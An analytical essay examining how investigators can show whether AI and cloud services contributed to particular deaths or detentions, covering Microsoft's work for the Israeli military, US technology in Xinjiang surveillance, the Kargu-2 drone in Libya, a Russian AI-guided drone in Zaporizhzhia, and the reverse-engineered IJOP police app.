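In January 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call published an investigation based on commercial records from Israel's defence ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, some of which the news site Drop Site News had obtained. *Report exposes Microsoft deepening ties with Israeli military* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that the army's reliance on Microsoft surged during the most intensive phase of the bombing of Gaza. In February the Associated Press published a report based on internal company data and interviews with six current and former members of the Israeli army and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

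These records prove beyond serious doubt that the military had the product. AP's reporters saw the terms of a three-year, $133 million contract that began in 2021, and found at least 635 subscriptions to Microsoft services under the names of units, bases and projects. The buyers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, included Unit 8200 and Ofek, the air force unit that manages databases of potential targets. A subscription in Ofek's name links the product to the bombing much more closely than a ministry-wide contract does. But it doesn't show what Ofek did with the product, and being a customer doesn't imply use in targeting, since the army's legal corps was a customer too.

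In the usage data, translation made up about half of the army's average monthly consumption of AI services in the first year of the war, and GPT-4 about a quarter. +972 Magazine reported that monthly consumption in October 2023 was seven times its level in the month before the war, and that by March 2024 it was 64 times that level. The AP put the March 2024 figure at nearly 200 times. The two outlets used slightly different baselines and may have counted different services. When a baseline is small, a slight change in it can greatly change the multiple, and the army had begun to buy GPT-4 only in August 2023. Its use of cloud storage, which was already well established, rose by 60%. Both multiples show that AI use grew fast, but neither shows how much the army was using.

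About a third of the purchases were for "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to the internet. The reporters reasonably took this as a sign that the army used the tools for combat and intelligence, not only for administration. Two sources in Unit 8200 confirmed that military intelligence bought Azure services to gather intelligence. But an army might also isolate its personnel files, so the air gap alone is modest evidence.

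The most specific item is a support request sent about two weeks after the Hamas attack. Someone at "Glilot – 8200", the base that houses Unit 8200, asked Microsoft to postpone planned maintenance for the rest of the year because any downtime could have "a direct impact on life-saving systems". The request gives a unit, a place, an approximate date and a claimed purpose. But the actual purpose could be anything from a hostage search to target selection, and the person asking had a reason to make it sound urgent.

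The records also show that the defence ministry paid $10 million for 19,000 hours of support from Microsoft engineers between October 2023 and June 2024, roughly the work of 13 full-time employees. An intelligence officer said that Microsoft's developers had worked so closely with his unit before the war that they might as well have been soldiers. This evidence bears more on what the company could have known than on causation.

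### From a bill to a bombed house

Suppose the air force in the invented example rents a translation service from a cloud company. An investigator wants to know whether a translated phone call led the air force to put the family's house on its target list. She has the contract and the monthly bills. The contract shows access, meaning that an officer could have run an intercepted call through the service. The bill for the month of the strike shows activity, in this case 50,000 translated calls.

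A monthly bill for 50,000 translated calls doesn't show whether the translation service contributed to a particular strike. If the air force hit 1,000 targets that month, it may have translated 500 calls about each of 100 targets and none about the rest, or 50 calls about each of the 1,000. The service would have played a part in a tenth of the strikes in the first case and all of them in the second, but the bill would be the same. Many of the calls may also have led to no strike at all.

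To establish whether a machine translation service contributed to an air strike that killed a family, an investigator needs the target file, if it cites the intelligence behind the decision. Suppose the file gives the reference number of an intercepted call. The service's request log shows that someone submitted the same call at 02:10, and an officer approved the family's house as a target at 09:05. Together these records show that the air force used the service in this strike. To show that the service contributed to the deaths, the investigator would also need the original recording, a careful new translation, and the rest of the file. If the service mistranslated the call and nothing else pointed to the house, it contributed to the family's death.

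An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that a machine translation had confused two meanings of an Arabic word, which can refer to a payment or to the grip on a grenade launcher's tube. The person checking the translation missed the mistake at first, but the officer happened to be there and caught it. Otherwise, he said, people talking about payments might have ended up on target lists. He also described a spreadsheet titled "finals" that was the only incriminating item in several people's files. It listed at least 1,000 school pupils sitting exams. His examples show how a translation tool could contribute to a death, though the AP does not report which company's tool made the mistake.

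The AP also tried to connect AI with one strike. In November 2023 an Israeli aircraft bombed a car in southern Lebanon, killing three sisters aged 10, 12 and 14 and their grandmother. The girls' mother, Hoda Hijazi, was driving and survived. Reporters found security footage of the family loading water into the car shortly before the strike. They also matched the road in a video released by the military with satellite images. An Israeli intelligence officer said AI had helped pinpoint every target for three years. In this case, he said, it had probably pinpointed a house, and people in the target room then decided to strike a car that had left it. Another source confirmed that the strike was a mistake but did not explain it.

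There is excellent evidence of what happened on the road, but the only evidence that AI was involved is one officer's inference from general practice, and he said the error could have happened at any point. A military spokesman denied that AI played a part during the strike itself but refused to say whether it had helped select the target, the stage the officer was talking about. The Microsoft records don't connect any of the 635 subscriptions to the car.

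### "No evidence to date"

Microsoft declined to comment on the AP's story. On 15 May 2025 it published an unsigned statement acknowledging that it had sold advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025). Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it supplied the defence ministry with software, professional services, Azure storage and AI services including translation. It said it had also given emergency help to find hostages in the weeks after 7 October, approving some requests and refusing others.

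Microsoft said it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm, which it did not name. It said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI technologies to target or harm people in Gaza. In the same statement, it said it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does in government clouds that other companies supply.

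The more likely a search was to uncover a system's use, the more finding nothing counts against that use. Suppose an investigator is 50% confident that the army used Azure to plan strikes. She thinks interviews with Microsoft employees and a search of company documents would have a 90% chance of missing this, because the planning took place inside the army. If the army had not used Azure this way, the review would certainly find nothing. Finding nothing therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which lowers her confidence from 50% to about 47%.

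The review had not identified any use by the Israeli army that broke Microsoft's terms of service, but within five months the company had found evidence that led it to cut off an Israeli unit. This gives a rough indication of how much the review could miss.

### Unit 8200's store of phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the three outlets reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked Microsoft documents that the Guardian obtained. Yossi Sariel, then head of the unit, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and engineers from both sides then built a separate area of Azure for the unit. Before that, Unit 8200 could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. Several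 Israeli sources said it wanted the new system to store "a million calls an hour".

The documents suggest that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, which the Guardian equated to about 200 million hours of audio. Neither figure measures how many calls were stored, because dozens of units rented space on Azure and the reporters acknowledged that they could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. The conversion also implies about 57 megabytes per hour of audio, which is typical of a music file. Compressed phone calls can be a tenth that size, so the true number of hours could be much higher, or much lower if other units' files filled most of the space.

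The documents establish the storage, but the evidence of its purpose comes from the sources. Three intelligence officers said that the unit had used the store to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza and that the store was often a basis for arrests in the West Bank. This is direct testimony of use across a campaign, which is much more than a bill can show. But +972 Magazine gives no date, place or victim for any of those strikes.

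One officer's account makes it harder to establish whether a search of the recordings contributed to an arrest. He said that when the army needs to arrest someone and lacks a good enough reason, the store of recordings is "where they find the excuse". If so, the army had already chosen the person before anyone searched the recordings. The search might still have contributed to the arrest if a military judge or a superior would have refused the arrest without it.

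The sources also disagree on what the army would have done without Microsoft. Several said Sariel approached the company because the military's own servers could not hold so much data. If they are right, Microsoft made a surveillance system of this size possible, at least until another cloud company offered the same. But a source familiar with the project said that buying servers and processors would have cost significantly less. If the army could have done that, Microsoft mainly made the system quicker or more convenient to build.

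Microsoft said that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, and that the company had not known about the surveillance of civilians. An intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary heard about audio files and full servers and did not "have to be a genius to figure it out". After publication, the Israeli military said that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data, a claim that Microsoft's own findings soon made very hard to believe.

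### The cut-off and what followed

Nine days after the report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft had disabled some services for a defence ministry unit that he did not name. He wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

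The investigators read Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but the company's privacy commitments barred them from opening anything the ministry stored. Microsoft therefore confirmed that the ministry used AI services and where it kept data, but did not confirm that the data were phone calls and made no finding about airstrikes. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside the company had information that Microsoft could not access. The reporters could describe what the files contained, but unlike Microsoft, they had only a partial view of the account.

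By then the unit had probably moved the recordings. *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, in which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre extracts the Guardian's coverage, reports that the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. According to Lawfare, a site that covers national security law, Israeli officials told local media that the unit had backed up its data before losing access. Publishing before the evidence is safe may prompt the operator to move it, though in this case publication also prompted the company's inquiry.

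If the unit did move to Amazon without losing any capability, that weakens the but-for case against Microsoft for what the unit did after the move. It weakens the case much less for 2022 or 2023, when engineers had only just built the system and a replacement might have taken a year or more.

Alon Haimovich, Microsoft's country chief in Israel, left in May 2026 after an internal investigation into the subsidiary's dealings with the defence ministry, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft sacks head of Israeli branch*, which cited the Israeli business newspaper Globes. Microsoft France temporarily took over the subsidiary. Globes also reported that the ministry wanted to renew its contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026).

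The inquiry ended on 4 June 2026. Microsoft said in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September and that nobody had examined the ministry's content at any stage. It promised stricter review of national security contracts before signing, closer oversight of employees with foreign security clearances, and more guidance and reporting channels for staff. It neither repeated nor withdrew the statement that it had found no evidence of harm.

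### American technology in Chinese policing

A second AP investigation, published in September 2025 after three years of work, came closer to individual victims. It examined US technology in China's police surveillance. *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* (Kang, 2025) lists the documents behind it. A whistleblower had taken thousands of pages of classified blueprints and accounting ledgers out of Huadi, a Chinese military contractor that worked with IBM. The reporters also had more than 20,000 emails and a database from Landasoft, a surveillance company that had once resold IBM software. In addition, they had over 4,000 procurement bids, most from the digital magazine ChinaFile, and hundreds of pieces of marketing material.

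The leaked files reached the AP through intermediaries who would not be named, so an outsider can't check the chain of custody. Reporters looked up phone numbers from the Landasoft files and compared the contents with public records. Three outside specialists judged the classified blueprints authentic, and one told Kang they were consistent with hundreds of similar documents he had seen. A good forger would also try to match real documents, but forging 20,000 emails that match company registers would take a lot of work.

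Landasoft's software powered the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang whose mobile app Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered. The software drew on a central police database to tag people with labels such as "studied abroad". Officials questioned the people it picked out, calculated their risk scores and decided whom to detain. According to leaked documents described in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of 2017, and police detained most of them.

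In February 2018 the platform flagged Parida Qabylqai, an ethnic Kazakh pharmacist at a military hospital, for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss told her there must be a mistake, then found her name on the platform and said she would end up in the camps. An officer made her sign a confession, and police took her to a camp. People there told her they didn't need to explain anything because her name was on the list.

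Her account covers presence, use and contribution. Her boss knew her and saw no reason to suspect her until he checked the system, which is unusually good evidence that the listing led to her detention. The account rests on her memory, but it fits the leaked copy of the software and interviews with 16 former Xinjiang police officers, officials and engineers. Former officials also described arrest quotas, so without the platform the police might have detained just as many people, though perhaps not her.

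The evidence becomes weaker further up the supply chain. IBM had licensed Landasoft to sell i2, a program that finds connections in police data, and a Landasoft manager later wrote that the company's own platform "is developed based on i2". IBM said it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. Landasoft signed its contracts with the Xinjiang police in autumn 2015. If these dates are right, IBM contributed to Qabylqai's detention mainly by making a product that a former partner copied. IBM also said it had no record of i2 sales to Xinjiang's public security bureau, while the leaked emails show its agents selling the program to Xinjiang police. Both could be true if IBM never recorded its agents' sales.

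The AP's other main case is the Yang family, farmers in eastern China who have spent 16 years contesting the seizure of their land. They have tried to travel to Beijing about 20 times in recent years, and men have repeatedly seized them, often before they set off. Maintenance contracts show that the police systems that track them run on equipment from IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco and Seagate. But more than a dozen cameras also surround the house, and police follow the father. Police could have learned of a trip from an officer watching the gate or from a computer alert about a train ticket. A record of an alert made before the police set out would help to show which it was. Even then, police could probably have run the database on another manufacturer's servers.

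IBM, Dell, Cisco, Intel, Amazon's cloud division and others said that they complied with export controls, but a sale that complied could still have contributed to a detention. IBM called any past dealings with Chinese agencies "old, stale interactions" and said that any misuse of older systems was outside its control. Amazon's reply was more useful as evidence because it addressed the facts. It said that Landasoft had used very limited cloud services for a brief period, and not for the software in the Xinjiang crackdown.

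Marketing material helps show what sellers knew. In 2019 Dell used its official social media account to promote a laptop with "all-race recognition" for Chinese police, according to the Associated Press's *Detailed findings from AP investigation* (2025). The advertisement is good evidence that Dell expected the feature to appeal to police, but weak evidence that the laptop could recognise anyone's race or that police used it on a particular person.

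### Albanese on supply as contribution

Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, went further in using what companies supply as evidence of what they contribute. Her report, *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide* (Albanese, 2025), covers arms makers, technology firms, builders, banks and universities. She built a database of about 1,000 corporate entities from more than 200 submissions. She sent the facts behind her allegations to more than 45 of the entities named in the report, and 18 replied.

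Albanese uses the scale in the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a company may cause a harm, contribute to it or be directly linked to it through its business relationships. She argues that recent rulings by international courts connect any corporate involvement in the occupation with violations of international law. Companies that continue to deal with parts of Israel's economy or military connected to the occupied territory may therefore have knowingly contributed to those violations. The harm in this argument is the occupation or the military campaign as a whole, so a company can contribute to it without being tied to a particular strike. That may be a workable basis for a company's legal duties, but it doesn't establish what caused particular deaths.

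Her finding on Palantir, the US data-analysis company, shows the difference. PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports that she found reasonable grounds to believe that Israel had used Palantir's AI platform in its "unlawful use of force" in Gaza. The evidence PassBlue mentions is the "strategic partnership" with Israel's defence ministry that Palantir announced in January 2024. *Palantir Technologies Inc*, a profile by AFSC, a Quaker organisation that campaigns against such contracts, reports that the company had described high demand from Israel for new tools and said the partnership would help the "war effort". Palantir's announcement is strong evidence of a deal and makes some military use likely, but it doesn't show which units had the platform or what they did with it.

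Palantir rejected the allegations in its *Response to the UN SRHRP Letter* (2025), accusing Albanese of mixing purported fact-finding with "unsupported and unsubstantiated allegations". According to The Decoder's summary, Palantir had already told the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a group that tracks companies' conduct, that the Israeli targeting systems were independent of its technology and older than the partnership. The dates support the claim that the systems are older. The AP reports that the army launched the Gospel in early 2021, and officers described using Lavender in the first weeks of the war, months before the partnership was announced.

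However, the reply concerns programs that Palantir says it did not build, and leaves open what the army did with Palantir's own platform after January 2024. In Microsoft's case, reporters had records of subscriptions by unit, monthly consumption and support requests, and still could not link them to a specific strike. For Palantir, an investigator would need a list of the units that had the platform, and the date each one got it, before a target file would be useful.

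## Weapon wreckage and the question of autonomy

Investigators who collect the wreckage of an exploded drone can often show which weapon hit a place, who made its parts and roughly when. They can't establish this from a cloud company's ledger. It is much harder to show that software chose the target. The best-known claim that it did concerns a Turkish drone in Libya and comes from two paragraphs in a UN report.

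### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that carries explosives and dives into its target. Its maker, the Turkish state-owned company STM, advertised both a manual and an autonomous mode. In 2020 Turkey was backing Libya's Tripoli-based Government of National Accord against the forces of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar. In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by large armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and by other loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until a target appears. The panel wrote that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with their operator.

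The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary piloted drone made any of these attacks. The second sentence describes the weapons' setup, and a drone that does not require a connection may still have one. The panel gives no date, place or victim for an attack by a Kargu-2. Press reports put the attack in March 2020, but the only March date in the passage is the 27th, when the Libyan prime minister announced the offensive. The panel identified the transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya on 27 May.

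The phrase "significant casualties" in the next paragraph refers to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems, but James Vincent of The Verge, in an otherwise careful article that Rešlová reproduces, applied it to Haftar's forces. The panel never wrote that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, as legal scholars pointed out in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021).

The source of the claim about autonomy is also unclear. One footnote covers the panel's whole account of how foreign weapons changed the war. It lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary, without matching any of them to a particular sentence. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* attributed the claim to a single confidential source. But the footnote that cites one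 confidential source belongs to a later sentence about electronic jamming.

The annex on the Kargu-2 is a one-page infographic, one of a series in which the panel documented breaches of the arms embargo. The panel included it to show that Turkey had supplied the drone, which would have broken the embargo whether or not anyone ever used the autonomous mode. No member of the panel appears to have publicly clarified the passage since.

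### How two paragraphs became a killing

The press found the passage in late May 2021. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating as fact that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, then added "If confirmed". Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, went further. Its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* replaced the panel's mention of ordinary armed drones with an ellipsis, leaving only the autonomous weapons in the sentence. DroneXL's *First person killed by Turkish killer drone* cited the UN in its headline as the source for the death. A later Editorji story described an attack on one soldier without any command from the operator. It cited another website, which had cited a UN document, but the panel mentions no such soldier.

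The American broadcaster NPR said in a story carried by GPB that the panel had not explicitly reported a death. It also cited Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, who noted that the panel had not made clear which mode the drone was in. McDonald pointed out elsewhere that howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

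STM and the Turkish government denied the claim. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator must press a button before the drone attacks, according to The EurAsian Times. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that Turkish forces never attack a target they cannot identify with certainty and that people also control the flight to it. But TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* also quotes him as saying, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field."

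Turkish military sources gave a slightly different account in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'*. They confirmed that forces had used the Kargu-2 in Libya several times, and said that it flew to the target area autonomously but that operators on the ground decided when to strike. Their account contradicts Demir on navigation, and it is a little more credible than the official denials because the sources admitted to using a weapon that Turkey had supplied in breach of an embargo. None of these people is a neutral witness, and STM had a commercial reason to advertise autonomy and, after the panel's report, a diplomatic reason to deny it.

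There is good evidence that someone used the Kargu-2 in Libya, but no one has proven that it ever attacked in autonomous mode.

### Four functions behind one word

Wreckage might not have settled the matter either. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an essay from the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that an autonomous drone looks like any other. People on the ground in Libya could not have seen whether an operator was connected to it. The manufacturer's specifications are weak evidence because defence contractors tend to make grand claims about AI. According to the essay, even examining the weapon's insides will not always show what it can do.

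The word "autonomous" is part of the difficulty. UNIDIR guesses that the drones in Libya could pick out moving objects on video but could not set priorities or carry out complex tactics, which would put them somewhere between a heat-seeking missile and a killer robot. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) treats autonomy as a spectrum of capabilities and notes that there is still no accepted benchmark for deciding whether a given object is a fully autonomous weapon. An investigator does better to look for particular functions than to use the label, and four functions matter most here.

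| Function | What the drone does | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Finds its way to a place without a pilot | A satellite receiver, or a camera and stored images of the terrain |
| Tracking | Stays locked on a target that a person has picked | A camera, a processor and a link that let the person see the target |
| Recognition | Detects a class of object, such as trucks | A trained model and its list of classes |
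| Selection | Picks an object and attacks it without approval | Code that turns a detection into a steering command with no step for a person |

One camera and one processor can serve all four functions, so the parts alone are poor evidence of which functions a weapon performed. A drone may recognize every truck and mark it on its pilot's screen, then wait for an instruction rather than select a target itself. In a weapon with two modes, a single setting may determine whether it selects its own targets. A Kargu-2 recovered in Libya would have had the same camera, processor and radio in either mode, so an investigator would have needed to know how it was set on the day of the attack.

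### Taking apart the Zaporizhzhia drones

Ukraine has produced much better physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small Russian attack drone that resembles a model aeroplane, flew towards a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the three people the drone killed: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

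Kramer (2026) reported the case for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage told him that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station. They said that once it was close, it chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, by itself. They based this on several kinds of physical evidence from this drone and others that had hit the city.

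The processor board is the easiest evidence to check. Officials showed reporters the debris of two of the drones that had failed to explode. The reporters photographed the computer inside each one and sent the pictures to Nvidia, which confirmed that they showed its Jetson Orin, a small computer for robotics and computer vision that costs a few hundred dollars.

Markings and serial numbers can show when a factory made a part, and sometimes who bought it. In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer module, with markings dating it to March 2025, in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. The missile must have been built after that date, and Russia must have obtained the module after Western countries restricted such exports. The date does not show what the module did in the missile. Investigators also often cannot trace a part through all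 its buyers. Nvidia says it does not sell the module in Russia, but resellers offer it widely, and the company says it cannot track each device after resale.

Investigators next look for a link to a pilot. On 1 July, five days before the deaths, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, described a Molniya drone that had attacked an important site and carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna. InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* ("This is a bad sign", 2026) reported that he had seen the same design in the V2U, another Russian drone. Gwara Media (2026) reported that Russian forces had used the V2U to attack gas stations in Kharkiv in May. Beskrestnov also said it was only a matter of time before Russia's long-range Shahed drones used AI to identify targets. If they were not yet doing so, a processor in a Shahed recovered this summer was more likely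 there for navigation.

A missing antenna is strong evidence that no pilot steered the drone by radio if the drone landed intact, but it means little if the drone blew apart. A pilot could still have steered an intact drone through a fibre-optic cable, which is common in this war, or the drone could have flown to preset coordinates with nobody steering. A cable should leave a spool in the wreckage, but preset coordinates leave no such trace.

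Radio monitoring can support the physical evidence. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times report by a Russian news site in exile, the drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting. A pilot aiming a drone by radio needs its video signal, so the lack of transmissions is good evidence that nobody was aiming these drones by radio, provided the monitoring equipment would have picked up a signal.

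The memory is the most valuable part and the least likely to survive. A careful examiner copies it before switching the computer on, because starting up can overwrite files. Encryption may still make the copy useless. In this case, Ukrainian officials said the module was not encrypted. They found images of the terrain, which let the drone follow landmarks, and code that showed which kinds of object it was trained to recognise and attack.

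This kind of luck matters more with autonomous weapons than with piloted ones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that a drone without a data link may leave no operator log or video feed. The only record may be on board, next to the explosive, so investigators will learn mostly from drones that failed to explode.

The same article discusses a claim for which there is no physical evidence. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that in about mid-2024 ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications near Chasiv Yar, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some without human approval. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this. His account may be true, but he is the only source for it, he works in the industry that makes such drones, and it would be very hard to check now.

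### What each find adds

Suppose investigators recover 100 drones, 20 of which choose their own targets. All 20 of these autonomous drones contain a certain board. So do 64 of the other 80, because the board also helps a drone navigate or stay locked on a target that its pilot has picked. Of the 84 drones with the board, 20 are autonomous, so finding the board in one of the recovered drones raises the probability that it chooses its own targets from 20% to 24%. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, the same as for the procurement contract in the invented airstrike.

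She then finds that the drone is intact and has no antenna or cable spool. Suppose that 54 of the 64 drones that have the board but do not choose their targets need a link to a pilot, and the other ten fly to preset points. She can rule out the 54, which leaves 30 drones. Of these, 20 are autonomous, so the probability is now 67%.

Finally, she reads the drone's memory and finds code for recognising propane tanks and steering into them. All 20 autonomous drones would have such code. One of the ten preset drones might have it too, perhaps as an unused leftover from a test. The probability that the drone was autonomous rises to 20 in 21, or about 95%.

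The figures are invented, but they show why a common part is weak evidence. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that the Nvidia module was the best evidence of Russian experiments with autonomous AI. It may be decent evidence of an experiment, since few people would put a computer like that in a cheap drone without a reason. But the same module has turned up in several types of Russian weapon, so it is much weaker evidence of what one drone did than the missing antenna or the code.

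Stronger evidence would include the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine what it recognises. With them, an engineer could run the model on photographs of gas stations and see whether it found the tanks. The rest of the firmware, the software that runs the drone's hardware, would show whether the drone attacked as soon as it detected a target or waited for a signal from a person. A mission log could give the time of each detection and each turn. A recording of the radio spectrum during the attack would let outsiders check for themselves whether anyone was sending commands.

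As far as published accounts show, Ukrainian officials have described the code but have not released it, and Nvidia confirmed only the make of the board. Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but it is also testing drones of the same kind in Crimea, according to its former defence minister, so its specialists probably understand what they found. Independent engineers with a copy of the memory could resolve most of the remaining doubt within days.

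*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises the possibility of adapting secure chips so that a military could assure others about how a drone makes decisions. The paper calls part of the idea "still quite speculative". It would also require the military's cooperation, which is unlikely from one that gets its computers through resellers to avoid export controls.

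### What the software contributed to three deaths

The evidence that an AI system was present and used in Zaporizhzhia is fairly strong, with one weak point. Meduza noted that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The two drones that reporters saw were different ones, largely intact. Officials said that the readable module came from the attack, but an exploded drone is less likely to have readable memory than an unexploded one, so the code may have come from another drone in the same group. This hardly matters if the drones were identical, but an army running an experiment might well load different software on each.

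It is harder to establish what the software contributed. Human operators picked the gas station, a place where civilians were likely to be. A drone with preset coordinates might have hit the same wall or the station itself. A piloted drone might have flown around the wall, hit the tanks and killed more people. The software steered the drone that killed these three people, so in a broad sense it contributed to their deaths, but that does not show that they died because a machine chose a target.

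The Insider reports that the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the gas station. Whether its target selection contributed to the deaths depends on what it was doing in the last few seconds. If it had already detected the tanks and turned towards them, its choice of target helped determine where it exploded. If it was still following landmarks, the failure was one of navigation, and the deaths would have been the same even if its target list had been empty. A mission log would show which of these happened. Without one, investigators can tell from the code what the drone could select, but not whether it had selected anything.

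Some coverage lost these details, as it had with Libya. Ruberry's (2026) headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, had no hedge. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". The Times reported that people selected the gas station and that the drone hit a wall.

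Nvidia's name is on the board found in the wreckage, but the company made a general-purpose computer that it says it sells to students, developers and startups. Whoever trained the model to recognise propane tanks, and whoever connected its output to the steering, had far more influence on how the drone behaved, but neither is named in the published findings.

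## Software and logs recovered from devices

A drone's memory seldom survives the explosion, but police phones, cars and chat accounts usually survive the harm involved. Outsiders have obtained software or records from all three in civilian cases. These show what a system did more directly than a contract or an officer's recollection can, though each kind of record omits something different.

### The police app in Xinjiang

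Police and other officials in Xinjiang use a mobile app to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the system that flagged the pharmacist Parida Qabylqai. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and later that year enlisted Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse-engineer it. It published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

An Android app is installed as compiled code, which software can turn back into something close to what the programmers wrote. Cure53 spent ten days examining the recovered code and the running app. Nobody on the project had a username or password, so Cure53 altered a copy of the app to let analysts open its screens one by one with typed commands. Some screens were empty or crashed, so the analysts read the code behind them instead. They also avoided doing anything that might alert the people who ran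 the servers.

The app collects personal data, takes reports from officers and sends them "investigative missions". One menu lists 36 types of people for special attention, including people who seldom use their front door and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Another lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. When a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, the app sends an officer the dates and the meter reading. The officer visits, picks an explanation from a menu (new appliances, renovation, farming or none) and decides whether the police should investigate further.

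The part of the code most closely related to detention handles "matched" people, whom a checkpoint has recognised by their face, identity card or phone. The app displays a form instructing the officer to collect information from them, hold them for interrogation or arrest them immediately. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “IJOP” 12.2018* (2018) prints part of the code for this form. If the arrest section is showing and the officer has not ticked its box, the app displays a message asking the officer to confirm the arrest. Cure53 thought headquarters probably set the instruction but officers might be able to edit it. The code therefore doesn't show whether the system or the officer decides on an arrest.

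Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the central system "remains largely a black box". Much of what the group could see consisted of simple rules, such as one that prompts an officer to investigate when a car's driver is not its registered owner. It was unclear whether the central system also runs more sophisticated analysis, so the app is good evidence that people are automatically flagged as suspicious but weak evidence that the system uses AI beyond simple rules.

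An app can also contain code that it never uses. Human Rights Watch had noticed a section of code for looking up books and suspected that officers used it to check for banned titles. Cure53 found that no other part of the app used this section, whose label came from a common barcode-scanning library. Programmers often import a library for one function and leave the rest unused.

Cure53 graded its 24 findings by certainty. Its index lists three as "proven", one as "evident", 15 as "assumed" and five as "unclear", though its introduction counts four as proven. The grades measure how sure Cure53 was that a feature violated human rights, not that the feature existed, so a low grade doesn't necessarily mean the technical evidence was weak. For instance, Cure53 graded a form for recording someone's bank account as only "assumed", although the source code confirmed that the form takes an account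 number.

### From the app's rules to named detainees

Human Rights Watch had also asked Cure53 to look for a list of 26 "sensitive countries", because it believed that the authorities detained Uyghurs for links to those countries. Cure53 found no such list in the app and suggested that it might exist as codes used elsewhere. A leaked spreadsheet provided evidence that the authorities applied a rule of this kind.

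Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses the Aksu List, a file named after the prefecture it came from. An anonymous source in Xinjiang supplied it in late 2018, and Radio Free Asia's Uyghur Service passed it on to Human Rights Watch in August 2020. It names more than 2,000 people in "political education" camps. For each person, it gives the date of detention, the reason for it, the batch in which the platform picked them out, and why the platform did so.

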